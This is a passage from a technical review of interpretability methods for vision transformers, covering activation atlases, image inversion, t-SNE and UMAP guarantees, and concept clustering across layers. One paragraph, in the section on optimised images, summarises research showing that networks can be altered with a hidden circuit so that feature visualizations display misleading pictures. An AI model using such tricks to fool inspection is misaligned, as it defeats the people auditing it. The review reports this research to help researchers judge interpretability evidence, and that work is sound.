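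Squared distance favours a faint version of a pattern over an exaggerated one. With the target $(1, 0)$, an activation of zero has a loss of 1, $(3, 0)$ has a loss of 4, and $(6, 0)$ has a loss of 25. The 2019 objective reverses this order, ranking $(6, 0)$ best and zero worst.

This matters for mixed cells because averaging shortens vectors. The average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of about 0.71, while both originals have length 1. Under the 2019 objective, doubling $v$ doubles every image's score, so the target's length doesn't affect the ranking. Squared distance is smallest when the activation matches the average, which is weaker than either original, so cells with varied contents will probably produce blander pictures.

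The published loss for UNI also omits the rescaling, called whitening, that Carter and colleagues used. Suppose one entry of the vector is typically 10 and another is typically 1. A 10% error adds 1 to the loss for the first entry and 0.01 for the second, so the optimizer will match the large entry first, even if it is nearly the same for all tissue. The UNI pictures should therefore show more of what all images have in common.

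Neither objective determines a unique image. The UNI target has 1,024 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Since only the class token has to match, two images could place their glands or nuclei quite differently and still have nearly the same loss.

### High frequencies and grid patterns

For transformers, describing the image by its spatial frequencies has not been enough to prevent noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) optimised images in this way for each ImageNet class of a ViT and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs, whereas images made for two older convolutional networks, LeNet and VGG, did not. Adding more random shifts and rotations did not solve the problem.

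Their remedy, MACO, uses the fact that each frequency has a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes all magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts frequencies back into pixels. The image then cannot contain more high-frequency energy than an average photograph.

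Fel and colleagues asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, activated an output unit more. People who had first seen MACO pictures made for that unit did better than those who had seen standard Fourier pictures. The standard pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures. The ViT was harder to interpret than either convolutional network in the test.

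Gustav and colleagues also used a Fourier parameterization, so this is a relevant warning, though not a direct refutation. Fel's participants judged pictures optimized for a single class score. An atlas picture has to match 1,024 numbers averaged from real images, which leaves less room for noise. Tissue also contains more fine texture than most photographs. In any case, MACO would need magnitudes computed from tissue slides.

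A constraint that makes a picture look more natural can also remove something the model responds to strongly. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO on a ViT variant, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like real ones.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real images to guide the generated image. For each channel of a layer, it sorts the activations of the generated image and of the reference images, then matches them by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the reference values are 2, 9 and 4. Then 5 gets the target 9, 3 gets 4, and 1 gets 2, so the mean squared error is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. This matching lets a pattern appear anywhere in the image but discourages repeating it more often than in the references.

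A ViT-Large with 16-pixel patches assigned the intended class to 25% of its standard Fourier pictures, 44% of its MACO pictures and 99.8% of its VITAL pictures. A separate CLIP model did so for 1.7%, 3.9% and 68%, compared with 65% of real photographs. VITAL pictures also did best in a study with 58 people. But VITAL needs reference images, which for an atlas would presumably be the members of the cell. The picture might then include details that those images share and the layer's activation does not contain. Matching only the average activation makes an uglier picture, though it is clearer where its details come from.

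Grid patterns have a simpler cause, which is that an objective combined over all tokens encourages repetition. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used such an objective to optimise images for single entries of a ViT-B/16's token vectors. In layers 1 and 2 they got periodic dots, lines and stripes, which they relate partly to the token grid. Before the first block, every patch passes through the same linear map, so whichever 16-pixel square best activates an entry is best in all 196 positions, and the optimal image is a tiling. Attention weakens this effect in later layers. A repeating texture in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer represents repeating textures. Class-token atlases don't add up patches, but attention still mixes information from all patches into the class token, so repetition may still increase the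 objective.

### What survives at each depth

Researchers can train a second network to turn activations into images instead of optimising each image separately. Rathjens and colleagues trained such inverse networks for several transformers, using a separate module to undo each stage of the model. For a ViT-B/16, images reconstructed from the final patch tokens still showed the objects' shapes, colours and positions. The original model classified 60% of these reconstructions correctly, compared with 84% of images reconstructed from the patch vectors before the first block. For DeiT III, which has the same architecture but was trained on much less data, the figures were 67% and 82%.

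To test whether the models preserve colour, the researchers recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a bus blue. The ViT reconstructions showed the new colours at every stage. In DETR, an object detector with a convolutional network before its transformer, the colours shifted back to typical ones, and the blue bus became red. When the researchers removed the later blocks of that convolutional network, the reconstructions kept more of the original detail. The loss of detail therefore seems to come largely from the convolutional part rather than from transformers themselves. Swin, a transformer that progressively merges neighbouring patches, kept most detail until its last two stages.

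The evidence for the ViT's intermediate layers is less direct. Rathjens and colleagues trained inverse modules only for its initial patch vectors and its final output, then fed the outputs of the layers in between into both. The module for the final output recovered shape and colour throughout. The module for the initial vectors produced strong tiling, which came from the module rather than the ViT, probably because the module handles each patch locally.

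Training also affects how much image detail patch tokens retain. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct images from the final patch tokens of many image encoders. They mainly compared SigLIP, which learns by matching images to text, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but also learns to write captions, match its own outputs and predict masked parts. SigLIP2's reconstructions were closer to the originals at all four image sizes, as measured by two separate models. The training data also differed somewhat (English only for SigLIP, multilingual for SigLIP2), so the extra training tasks may not explain the whole difference. UNI's training also included masked patches, so its patch tokens plausibly retain a lot of detail, but the study did not test UNI.

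Allakhverdov and colleagues also used 1,024 images to estimate a single matrix that only rotates and reflects token vectors. When they applied it to every SigLIP2 patch token, the reconstruction looked as if someone had swapped red and blue in the original image. The last layer of SigLIP2 therefore retains colour in a form that a linear operation can change consistently across images.

All these reconstructions use the complete set of patch tokens. For a ViT-B/16, that is 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image has colour values. A class-token atlas uses under 1% as many, and its pictures change with depth in the opposite direction. When Gustav and colleagues made atlases for all 24 layers of UNI, the pictures from later layers were more detailed and looked more like real tissue. This is probably because patch tokens gradually lose information about parts of the image while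 the class token is still gaining it. A vague picture from an early layer of UNI may therefore mean only that the class token still lacks details that the patch tokens already contain.

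## What projection, averaging and generated images can guarantee

Every picture in an atlas is made by projecting, averaging and optimising. Any of these steps can go wrong without making the picture look worse, because the optimiser produces an image for any vector it is given. Theorems now cover the projection and, to some extent, the optimised image. Averaging has been studied less, but a small example shows most of its possible effects.

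### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

t-SNE first turns distances between activations into similarities. For activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ among $n$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$. The software adjusts it until the point has a chosen effective number of neighbours, the perplexity, which is often about 30. On the map, the similarity $q_{ij}$ of two points is proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, and gradient descent moves the points to reduce

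$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Neighbours that the map places far apart have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$ and add a lot to this sum, while pairs with $p_{ij}$ near zero add almost nothing wherever the map places them. t-SNE therefore mainly penalises separating near neighbours.

The same formulas imply that t-SNE loses information about large distances and density. With $\sigma_i = 1$, a point at distance 10 has a weight of about 10⁻²², and one at distance 20 about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, so the map cannot show that the second point is twice as far away. Density is lost because $\sigma_i$ scales with local distances. If the distances inside one isolated group are ten times those inside another, its widths are also ten times larger and the similarities are the same, so t-SNE spreads both groups about equally. The number of activations in an atlas cell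 therefore measures density on the map, which need not match density in activation space.

UMAP pulls linked neighbours together and pushes random pairs apart. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that, when linked points lie very close together on the map, the pull is approximately a constant times

$$\sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the strength of a link. Spectral clustering, an older method that splits a network of neighbours where few links cross, minimises the same quantity. The original distances enter only through the link strengths. The gaps between islands depend on the push, which Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, found to control cluster boundaries and the distance between clusters.

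In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), 21 researchers, including one of UMAP's creators, warn against interpreting distances between clusters in t-SNE or UMAP maps. They compared six methods on four data sets. t-SNE preserved the most near neighbours, while two older methods that try to preserve variance or distances did better on the overall layout. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look more compact.

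Projection preserves even near neighbours only in part. According to *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all possible inputs. This rules out a general guarantee, but activations are far from arbitrary inputs, so the result can't be used to predict how inaccurate a given atlas is.

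### When t-SNE recovers true clusters

The first guarantees concern "early exaggeration", the opening phase of the optimisation, when the software multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant so that neighbours attract more strongly. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that a true cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the map during this phase, to a size that depends on how similar its points are to those in other clusters. Their proof assumes that the points start close together, which standard software ensures, and that two further conditions hold.

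The theorem requires every pair of points within a cluster to be reasonably similar. In a dataset of $n$ points, each point's similarities to the others sum to about $1/n$. If that total were spread evenly over a cluster of $m$ points, each pair would have a similarity of about $1/(nm)$, and the theorem requires at least a tenth of that for every pair. The colorectal atlas has about 80,000 images, or roughly 8,900 per class. With a perplexity of 30, most of an image's total similarity is concentrated on a few dozen others, so most pairs within a class probably fall far below the threshold. Clusters of a few dozen images are more likely to meet it.

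The other condition concerns the optimiser's settings, and the standard settings meet it for up to roughly 24,000 points. The result can be extended to more points, but the clusters then shrink more slowly. The colorectal atlas is over three times the 24,000-point limit.

Shrinking clusters could still land on top of each other. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not rule it out. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE keeps clusters apart with high probability if they are roughly spherical, well separated and not too small. Let $b$ be roughly the typical squared distance within a cluster. For some number $\gamma$, all squared distances within the cluster must be at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and all squared distances between two clusters must be at least $(1+\gamma\log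 n)$ times the larger of their $b$ values.

These requirements conflict when a cluster contains near-duplicates. If even one pair of points is at a squared distance of $b/10$, $\gamma$ must be at least 9. With 80,000 points, squared distances between clusters must then be at least $103b$, so the clusters must be about ten times as far apart as typical members of one cluster. The colorectal data set has more than 1,100 images per slide, so near-duplicates are likely.

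Suppose each cluster is ideal, a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. t-SNE is then guaranteed to separate clusters whose centres are only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. For UNI's 1,024 dimensions, the radius is about 32 and the distance about 5.7. t-SNE can therefore separate clouds that overlap considerably, so a wide gap on the map does not imply a wide gap between the activations.

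Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked both sets of conditions in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. In two standard image benchmarks, 23% and 48% of the pairs within clusters violated the first theorem's similarity condition. None of the seven data sets they tested against the second theorem met its separation condition for any $\gamma$ they tried. They didn't test activations from an image model. However, elongated or curved groups fail both sets of conditions, and activations from tissue that changes gradually from healthy to cancerous could easily form such a group.

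Data sets that fail a condition lose the guarantee, but many still give useful maps. However, Yang and colleagues also found five large data sets where t-SNE showed no clear clusters although the similarities $p_{ij}$ had an obvious group structure. They tried other perplexities and better optimisers on the three smallest, but clear clusters still did not appear. Another method showed the clusters clearly, even though its layout was worse by t-SNE's loss. A smooth region of an atlas is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no distinct groups there.

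### Islands that exaggerate the gaps

Under these theorems, true clusters appear as islands on the map. But someone reading an atlas sees the islands and has to infer the clusters, and recent results on that inference are mostly negative.

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered data set there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged. The numerator and every term of the denominator are multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels.

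Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. A point is then three times as far from the other group as from its own. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 109, so the other group is only 4% farther away than the point's own. The silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.04, while the map stays the same.

Noise has nearly this effect in high dimensions. In the earlier example of two tissue classes, the 767 irrelevant numbers add about 1,534 to every squared distance, give or take 78. t-SNE cancels the 1,534 but not the fluctuations. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this cancellation can help filter out noise. Whether it counts as an error depends on the question. A t-SNE map may correctly show that two tissue types form groups, but it cannot show how strongly they differ relative to everything else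 that varies.

UMAP does not cancel the constant exactly, but in a small comparison on single-cell data it also produced much the same clusters for the original data and for a version with almost equal distances.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) come closest to the atlas setting in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They ran t-SNE on the features that a convolutional network, ResNet-18, computes for small photographs. Images that were ambiguous to the network often ended up inside well-separated clusters instead of between them. In a simulation with two overlapping groups, they moved an extra point steadily from one centre to the other, and its position on the map jumped between clusters when it was 47% to 48% of the way across. An image of the border between tumour and muscle might likewise land inside one region, and the atlas would then show a sharper separation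 between the two tissues than the layer makes.

They also added photographs of textures, which the network had not seen in training. Some landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. To address this, the team scores each point by how far it moves on the map when its activation changes moderately. Within three such clusters, this score ranked a texture above an ordinary photograph about 75% of the time. A separate score detects the small false clusters that appear when the perplexity is too low.

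Outliers can disappear in the same way. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map can place a single point extremely far from the rest, however extreme the data are. When they mapped 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the others, while a simple linear projection kept most of them apart. A single added point can also destroy clusters. When they added the average of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, the map lost two clear clusters, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Among 2,225 news articles, each described by 1,024 numbers, it took 220 such points to halve the map's silhouette score. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point.

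The t-SNE loss may favour worse maps than the software usually finds. If all points are equally similar, a perfect map would place them at equal distances from one another. In a plane, more than three points can be equally far apart only if they all sit in one spot. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the map with the lowest possible loss puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. Their theorem assumes one fixed width $\sigma$ for all points, whereas normal software shrinks the widths until each point has only a few neighbours. They also note that t-SNE may stop at a local solution that looks better. The result is therefore a reason not to treat a low loss as proof of a good map, but it does not predict that atlases will collapse.

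### The average of a mixed cell

Exaggerated gaps in the projection mislead people about the layout of an atlas but have little effect on the individual pictures, because those are made from averages of the original activations. The pictures are worse when dissimilar activations share a cell, which can happen because the projection places an outlier there or because the cell is large.

Suppose a cell contains two activations, (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), where the first neuron responds to glands and the second to muscle fibres. Their average is (2, 2, 0), which resembles neither. Inversion optimises a picture to produce this average, and a picture of faint glands among faint fibres may match it perfectly. A low loss shows only that the picture matches the average. The same picture could result if every image in the cell contained a little of both tissues.

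The variance within the cell distinguishes these cases. For $m$ activations $h_i$ with average $\bar h$,

$$\frac1m\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2=\lVert\bar h\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2 .$$

In the mixed cell, the average squared length is 16, of which 8 is the squared length of the mean and 8 is variance, so half of it is variation that the picture cannot show. If the members were (4, 0, 0) and (3.8, 0.2, 0), the average squared length would be 15.24, with 15.22 from the mean and 0.02 from variance. Real activations vary in hundreds of directions, so even a good cell will have substantial variance. A sensible baseline would be the variance among the same number of activations that are true neighbours in the original space.

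High variance could still mean one broad group instead of two separate ones. To find out, a researcher can retrieve the real images whose activations are closest to the average. If no image combines the two tissues, the closest activations in the example are the two members themselves. Both are 2.8 from the average, a distance equal to the average vector's length, and their images would show glands and fibres separately. If the data set does contain borders between the two tissues, with activations near (2, 2, 0), the search will return those images instead. The generated picture then represents them fairly, but they may belong to a different cell, so it is worth checking where they lie on the map.

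Gustav and colleagues recorded the mix of classes in each cell, which reveals some of these problems. But when they compared the pictures with pathologists' labels, they took the majority class as the correct answer, so a cell with 410 tumour images and 390 muscle images would count as tumour. The class mix also doesn't show differences within a class. A cell could be 100% tumour and still average two growth patterns that look nothing alike, while a cell split evenly between two cancers that look the same may have a good average.

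### Grid cells or clusters

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues tried three algorithms that cluster the activations directly, which would seem to avoid mixed cells, but they kept the grid. k-means divides the activations into a fixed number of groups so that each activation is close to its group's average. Spherical k-means does the same but measures closeness by angle. DBSCAN looks for dense regions of any shape, much as Vielhaben and colleagues did. The team called the resulting pictures "subjectively worse" than the grid's, and they also preferred the grid because everything stays in place as the reader zooms in.

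This is thin evidence against clustering. The article gives no number of clusters, settings or ratings by outside readers, and the people who judged the pictures had designed the grid method. If the number of groups is equal, the grid's advantage can't come from more uniform cells. K-means can start from the grid's own averages, and each round of reassigning activations to the nearest average and recomputing the averages either lowers the total variance within groups or leaves it unchanged. Grid pictures may look better partly because averaging dissimilar activations removes distracting detail.

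DBSCAN can find crescent-shaped clusters, but the average of such a cluster lies in the empty space inside the curve, so the image generated from that average can be poor even when the cluster is real.

de Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further computation on a two-dimensional map, and grouping activations by grid cell is such a computation. They recommend clustering in more dimensions and using the map only to explore and communicate. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes that order of steps for visualization in general. An atlas could follow it by averaging within high-dimensional clusters and using the map only to position the pictures, although it would lose the simple zoom. Carter and colleagues themselves left the choice between the two approaches open. Zooming is a good reason to keep the grid for browsing, but it has no bearing on whether the averages are representative.

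### What an optimised image reveals about a unit

An optimised picture of a single neuron involves no averaging, but it still reveals less than it seems to. Such pictures come from activation maximization, which searches for the image that excites a unit most. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image under optimisation. A unit in the altered network still responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised picture shows a doughnut. When they altered the pictures of the whole last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) achieves a similar deception in a CLIP vision transformer without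 changing its architecture, and offers a way to recover a feature's true meaning.

A theorem by Geirhos and colleagues applies even to networks that haven't been manipulated to mislead. Suppose a person knows which images excite a unit most and least, and how strongly the unit responds to each, and has to predict its response to other images. Always guessing the midpoint of the two responses is wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same two extreme images on which the rule does at least that badly. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, such as those that always increase with each input. Better guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example that the response changes very slowly as the image changes.

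A unit whose best image shows floppy ears could thus respond to car bodies in almost any way. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a real example. But the theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much more regular than the functions in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for exploration and recommend combining them with real images.

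The theorem does not apply directly to atlases. Inversion with squared distance searches for an image that matches a target activation, rather than one that produces the most extreme response, and the target comes from real activations. Atlas builders also know which images are in each cell, information that the theorem assumes is unavailable. But an atlas shows only one of the many images that can produce an activation, so researchers still need the real images.

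Geirhos and colleagues also devised a sanity check that could be adapted to atlases. For each class, they compared how InceptionV1 processes real photographs with how it processes a picture optimised for that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were about as similar to those of photographs from its own class as the activations of photographs from different classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. An optimised picture can therefore produce the right output even though the network processes it differently from photographs in most layers.

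UNI's atlas pictures could do the same, since only the class token at layer 14 has to match. Gustav and colleagues measured distances between generated and real images using features from several layers, but as a possible substitute for pathologists' judgements. The sanity check would use such distances to compare each picture with the members of its cell, layer by layer, with the similarity among those members as the upper limit. A low score would be evidence against the picture, but a high score would not prove it right, particularly in a mixed cell, where the members have little in common.

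## Separability across layers: clustering and labelled tests

Because t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate gaps, an atlas alone does not reliably show at what depth a model separates concepts. Some researchers therefore cluster the activations in more than two dimensions, without labels. Others use labelled patches or images and measure how well a simple rule can sort them based on one layer's activations. Of the clustering studies, the one by Vielhaben and colleagues comes closest to an activation atlas for general-purpose vision transformers. It also maps what a layer represents, but it uses real image patches instead of generated pictures.

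### From patches to clusters

The team compared four ViT-Base models: CLIP, DINO, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and one trained on ImageNet's labels. They ran a quarter of ImageNet's training images, sampled from all 1,000 classes, through each model. For each image and layer, they averaged squares of 4 by 4 neighbouring patch tokens and kept one average, favouring the centre of the image. This gave 315,770 vectors per layer, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of an image.

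They number the blocks from 1. They left block 12 out of the patch-token analysis, reasoning that only the class token enters the training loss there. That reason does not apply to the MAE, which learns through its patch tokens. They also ran the whole analysis on class tokens.

UMAP then reduced the 768 numbers to 50, about the most that the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, could handle. HDBSCAN starts by replacing the ordinary distance $d(a,b)$ with

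$$d'(a,b)=\max\{\mathrm{core}(a),\ \mathrm{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

where $\mathrm{core}(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its 20th nearest neighbour. This stops stray points from joining separate groups. Suppose a thin chain of points, each 0.5 from the next, runs between two dense groups. If the 20th neighbour of every point in the chain is at least 3 away, each link becomes at least 3 long and the groups stay apart.

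HDBSCAN gradually tightens a limit on this distance and records how the data break up. Vielhaben and colleagues treated each group of at least 50 vectors that did not split further as a concept, and the remaining vectors as noise. They also scored every vector's membership in every concept, based on how close the vector is to the concept's densest points and how long it stays attached as the limit tightens. A vector's scores can add up to much less than 1 if it probably belongs to no concept.

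### Comparing two clusterings

Cluster 12 in one layer has nothing to do with cluster 12 in the next, so the team compared pairs of patches instead. Let $P_i$ be the list of membership scores for patch $i$ in one layer, and $Q_i$ the list for the same patch in another. Their score, concept-based alignment, is

$$\mathrm{CBA}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big|\tfrac12\lVert P_i-P_j\rVert_1-\tfrac12\lVert Q_i-Q_j\rVert_1\Big| .$$

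(The published formula leaves out the factors of ½, which keep the score between 0 and 1.) If every patch belongs fully to one cluster, the score is the Rand index, the share of pairs on which the two clusterings agree. Suppose one layer groups four patches as AB and CD, and another groups them as ABC and D. Both layers put A and B together and separate D from A and B. They differ on the other three of the six pairs, so the score is 0.5.

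The index does not correct for chance. With 100 equal clusters in each layer, even two unrelated clusterings would agree on 98% of pairs, because both would put the two members of nearly every pair in different clusters. The values are therefore more useful for comparing layers than as absolute measures of agreement.

### Cluster quality at each depth

The share of noise was high in all four models but fell with depth. The team suspects that many noise points belong to real concepts with too few samples, since HDBSCAN and UMAP limited how many vectors the team could use. The compressed data reproduced the original distances less accurately in later layers. This error grew slightly in most models and by a large amount in the supervised one from layer 8. Agreement between two runs from different starting points also fell with depth, to about 0.84 in the late layers of most models.

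Less noise suggests that late layers contain more distinct groups, but the other two trends suggest that the method locates those groups less reliably. Some of the fall in agreement may come from the drop in noise. Two patches with almost no membership in any concept have nearly identical score lists, so they count as "together". Such a pair is an easy agreement if both patches are noise in both runs, and a layer with less noise has fewer of these pairs.

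The team also reports a score that compares density within clusters with density between them. It was moderate and similar for all models. They had chosen the UMAP and HDBSCAN settings, including a UMAP setting that lets neighbours pack tightly, to maximise a version of this score. The score therefore partly reflects those choices. It also describes the compressed data, where UMAP may already have widened the gaps between clusters.

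### Simpler definitions of a concept

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether defining concepts as clusters of arbitrary shape improves on three simpler definitions: single directions (found by principal component analysis, PCA), subspaces with several dimensions (MCD), and k-means clusters, where membership is based on the distance to the cluster's average. They assumed that a layer's most similar layer should be one of its neighbours, and counted how often this was true under all four definitions.

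| Share of layers whose best match is a neighbour | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens: PCA directions | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Patch tokens: MCD subspaces | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Patch tokens: k-means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patch tokens: density clusters | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Class token: PCA directions | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
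| Class token: MCD subspaces | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Class token: k-means | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Class token: density clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With 11 layers, each layer accounts for about 0.09 of the score. For patch tokens, k-means matched the density clusters on two models and was one layer behind on the other two, while simple directions beat the density clusters by one layer on DINO. The density clusters had a clearer advantage for class tokens, where k-means did worse on every model, although by only about one layer on CLIP and MAE.

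The test is also rather lenient. A method that sorted patches only by brightness might pass it easily, because brightness information probably changes gradually from layer to layer. The test shows that the density clusters describe neighbouring layers consistently, which an atlas of unaligned maps does not do, but it can't show that the clusters are meaningful. For patch tokens, k-means seems an acceptable substitute for density clustering that takes much less compute and doesn't need UMAP.

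### Where the representation changes

In CLIP, DINO and the MAE, the layers formed two blocks, split between layers 6 and 7, with similar patch tokens within each block. At the split, the clusters began to match ImageNet's class labels much better and the patches' positions in the image less well. The number of clusters, which had grown smoothly, began to rise faster. The clusters' average intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways their members vary) fell slightly in DINO and the MAE but kept rising in CLIP.

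The supervised model changed later and more suddenly. Between layers 9 and 10, the match with class labels jumped, and both the number of clusters and their intrinsic dimension increased sharply. Vielhaben and colleagues call this nucleation, meaning that patches condense into groups that correspond to the training classes. The term comes from earlier work that found the same effect in convolutional networks. UMAP's distances are least accurate in these layers, so the exact number of clusters is not very reliable. The jump in agreement with labels is more credible, because inaccurate clusters would normally match the labels worse.

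Class tokens behaved much like patch tokens in the three models other than DINO, except that class tokens in the first one or two blocks of CLIP and the MAE had little in common with those in later blocks. In DINO, the class-token clusters changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10, and their class alignment jumped as it did in the supervised model, although DINO was trained without labels. Its patch tokens showed no such jump. A reader could therefore infer a sudden reorganisation from an atlas of DINO's class tokens but not from an atlas of its patch tokens. Gustav and colleagues mapped class tokens from UNI, a deeper descendant of DINO, and these may not change at the same relative depth.

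### Concept maps at layers 6 and 11

The team made concept maps, which they also call atlases, to see how the clusters relate to each other. Each point is one cluster, illustrated by four randomly chosen patches outlined in their original images. UMAP places clusters with similar membership patterns close together. A point's colour indicates a broad category, such as "canine" or "vehicle", taken from the most common image labels in the cluster.

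At layer 6, the maps for all four models looked similarly orderly. Clusters captured structures, shapes and object parts, and the categories were mixed. At layer 11, dogs formed a clear region in CLIP, DINO and the MAE, and DINO and the MAE also grouped human necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised model's map was the least organised by meaning. A larger set of maps for DINO showed mostly colours at layer 1, mostly textures at layer 6, and more abstract concepts at layer 11.

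The authors suggest that supervised training has no reason to keep similar classes close, and that pushing them apart may even prevent confusion. That is plausible, but the way they measure distance between concepts offers another explanation. For two clusters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same layer, the distance is

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big|\,|P_i^\alpha-P_j^\alpha|-|P_i^\beta-P_j^\beta|\,\Big| .$$

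If every patch belongs wholly to one cluster, and two clusters hold shares $a$ and $b$ of the patches, the distance between them is about $2(a+b)(1-a-b)$, which depends only on their sizes. Two clusters of dog faces would be as far apart as a cluster of dog faces and an equally large cluster of trucks. Only partial memberships, such as a patch belonging partly to both dog clusters, carry information about meaning. If the supervised model's late clusters have sharper boundaries, its map could look disorganised even if its activations for different dogs remain close together.

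Average activation distances between the clusters, computed in the original 768 dimensions, could distinguish the two explanations. The authors also relied on their own inspection to judge what was "organised". The colours use the label of the whole image, so a patch of grass under a dog counts as canine.

### Following concepts between layers and models

Researchers can automatically link clusters in different layers, which they can't do with activation atlases because the maps aren't aligned. Vielhaben and colleagues count how many patches move from each cluster in one layer to each cluster in the next. They then trace a late concept backwards, keeping only the earlier clusters that supply a large enough share of its patches. For a cluster of apples at layer 9 of the supervised model, this gives a branching history of the earlier clusters its patches came from. Patches that were noise in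 an earlier layer drop out, so the histories have gaps.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, follow whole images instead. They ran 150,000 ImageNet images through a supervised ViT-Base and used k-means to sort them into 20 clusters at each of blocks 0, 4 and 8 (numbered from 0) and 100 clusters at the output. An image's path is its sequence of cluster numbers. Of the 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

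The paper takes this as evidence that the model concentrates on few routes, but 150,000 images can follow at most 150,000 paths. If the images were spread evenly at random, they would follow about 137,000 different paths, nearly five times the number observed, so there is real concentration. Some of it would arise even if the layers were unrelated, because some clusters are larger than others.

To describe the clusters, a language model, GPT-4o mini, named the visual difference between images whose paths differ at only one layer. Its labels for block 0 included "cool blue hues" and "objects on black backdrop". At block 4, images on one bird-related path split into clear skies, cloudy backgrounds, natural perches and man-made perches. Another path split at block 8 into groups such as water environments and side-profile animals. At the output, the labels included scorpion silhouettes and spiral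 shells. This order roughly matches the one the DINO concept maps suggest.

However, each label depends on the rest of the path, so "natural perches" need not describe the whole cluster. The prompt also told the language model to avoid category names, which favours visual descriptions at every depth. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured how well paths predict a model's output, but only on small convolutional networks. On a hair-colour classifier, the output clusters alone reproduced 71% of the predictions and full paths 81%, so the earlier clusters contained information that the coarse output clusters had lost.

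Comparing different models is harder because they have no activations in common. Vielhaben and colleagues found that the early halves of the four models were more alike than the late halves, and that DINO and the MAE resembled each other more than either resembled CLIP or the supervised model. They also used the Hungarian algorithm to pair individual concepts across models. It finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. At layer 6, DINO and the MAE shared concepts such as zebra stripes and blurriness, while a fog-like texture matched poorly. In later layers, matched pairs included owl faces and flames.

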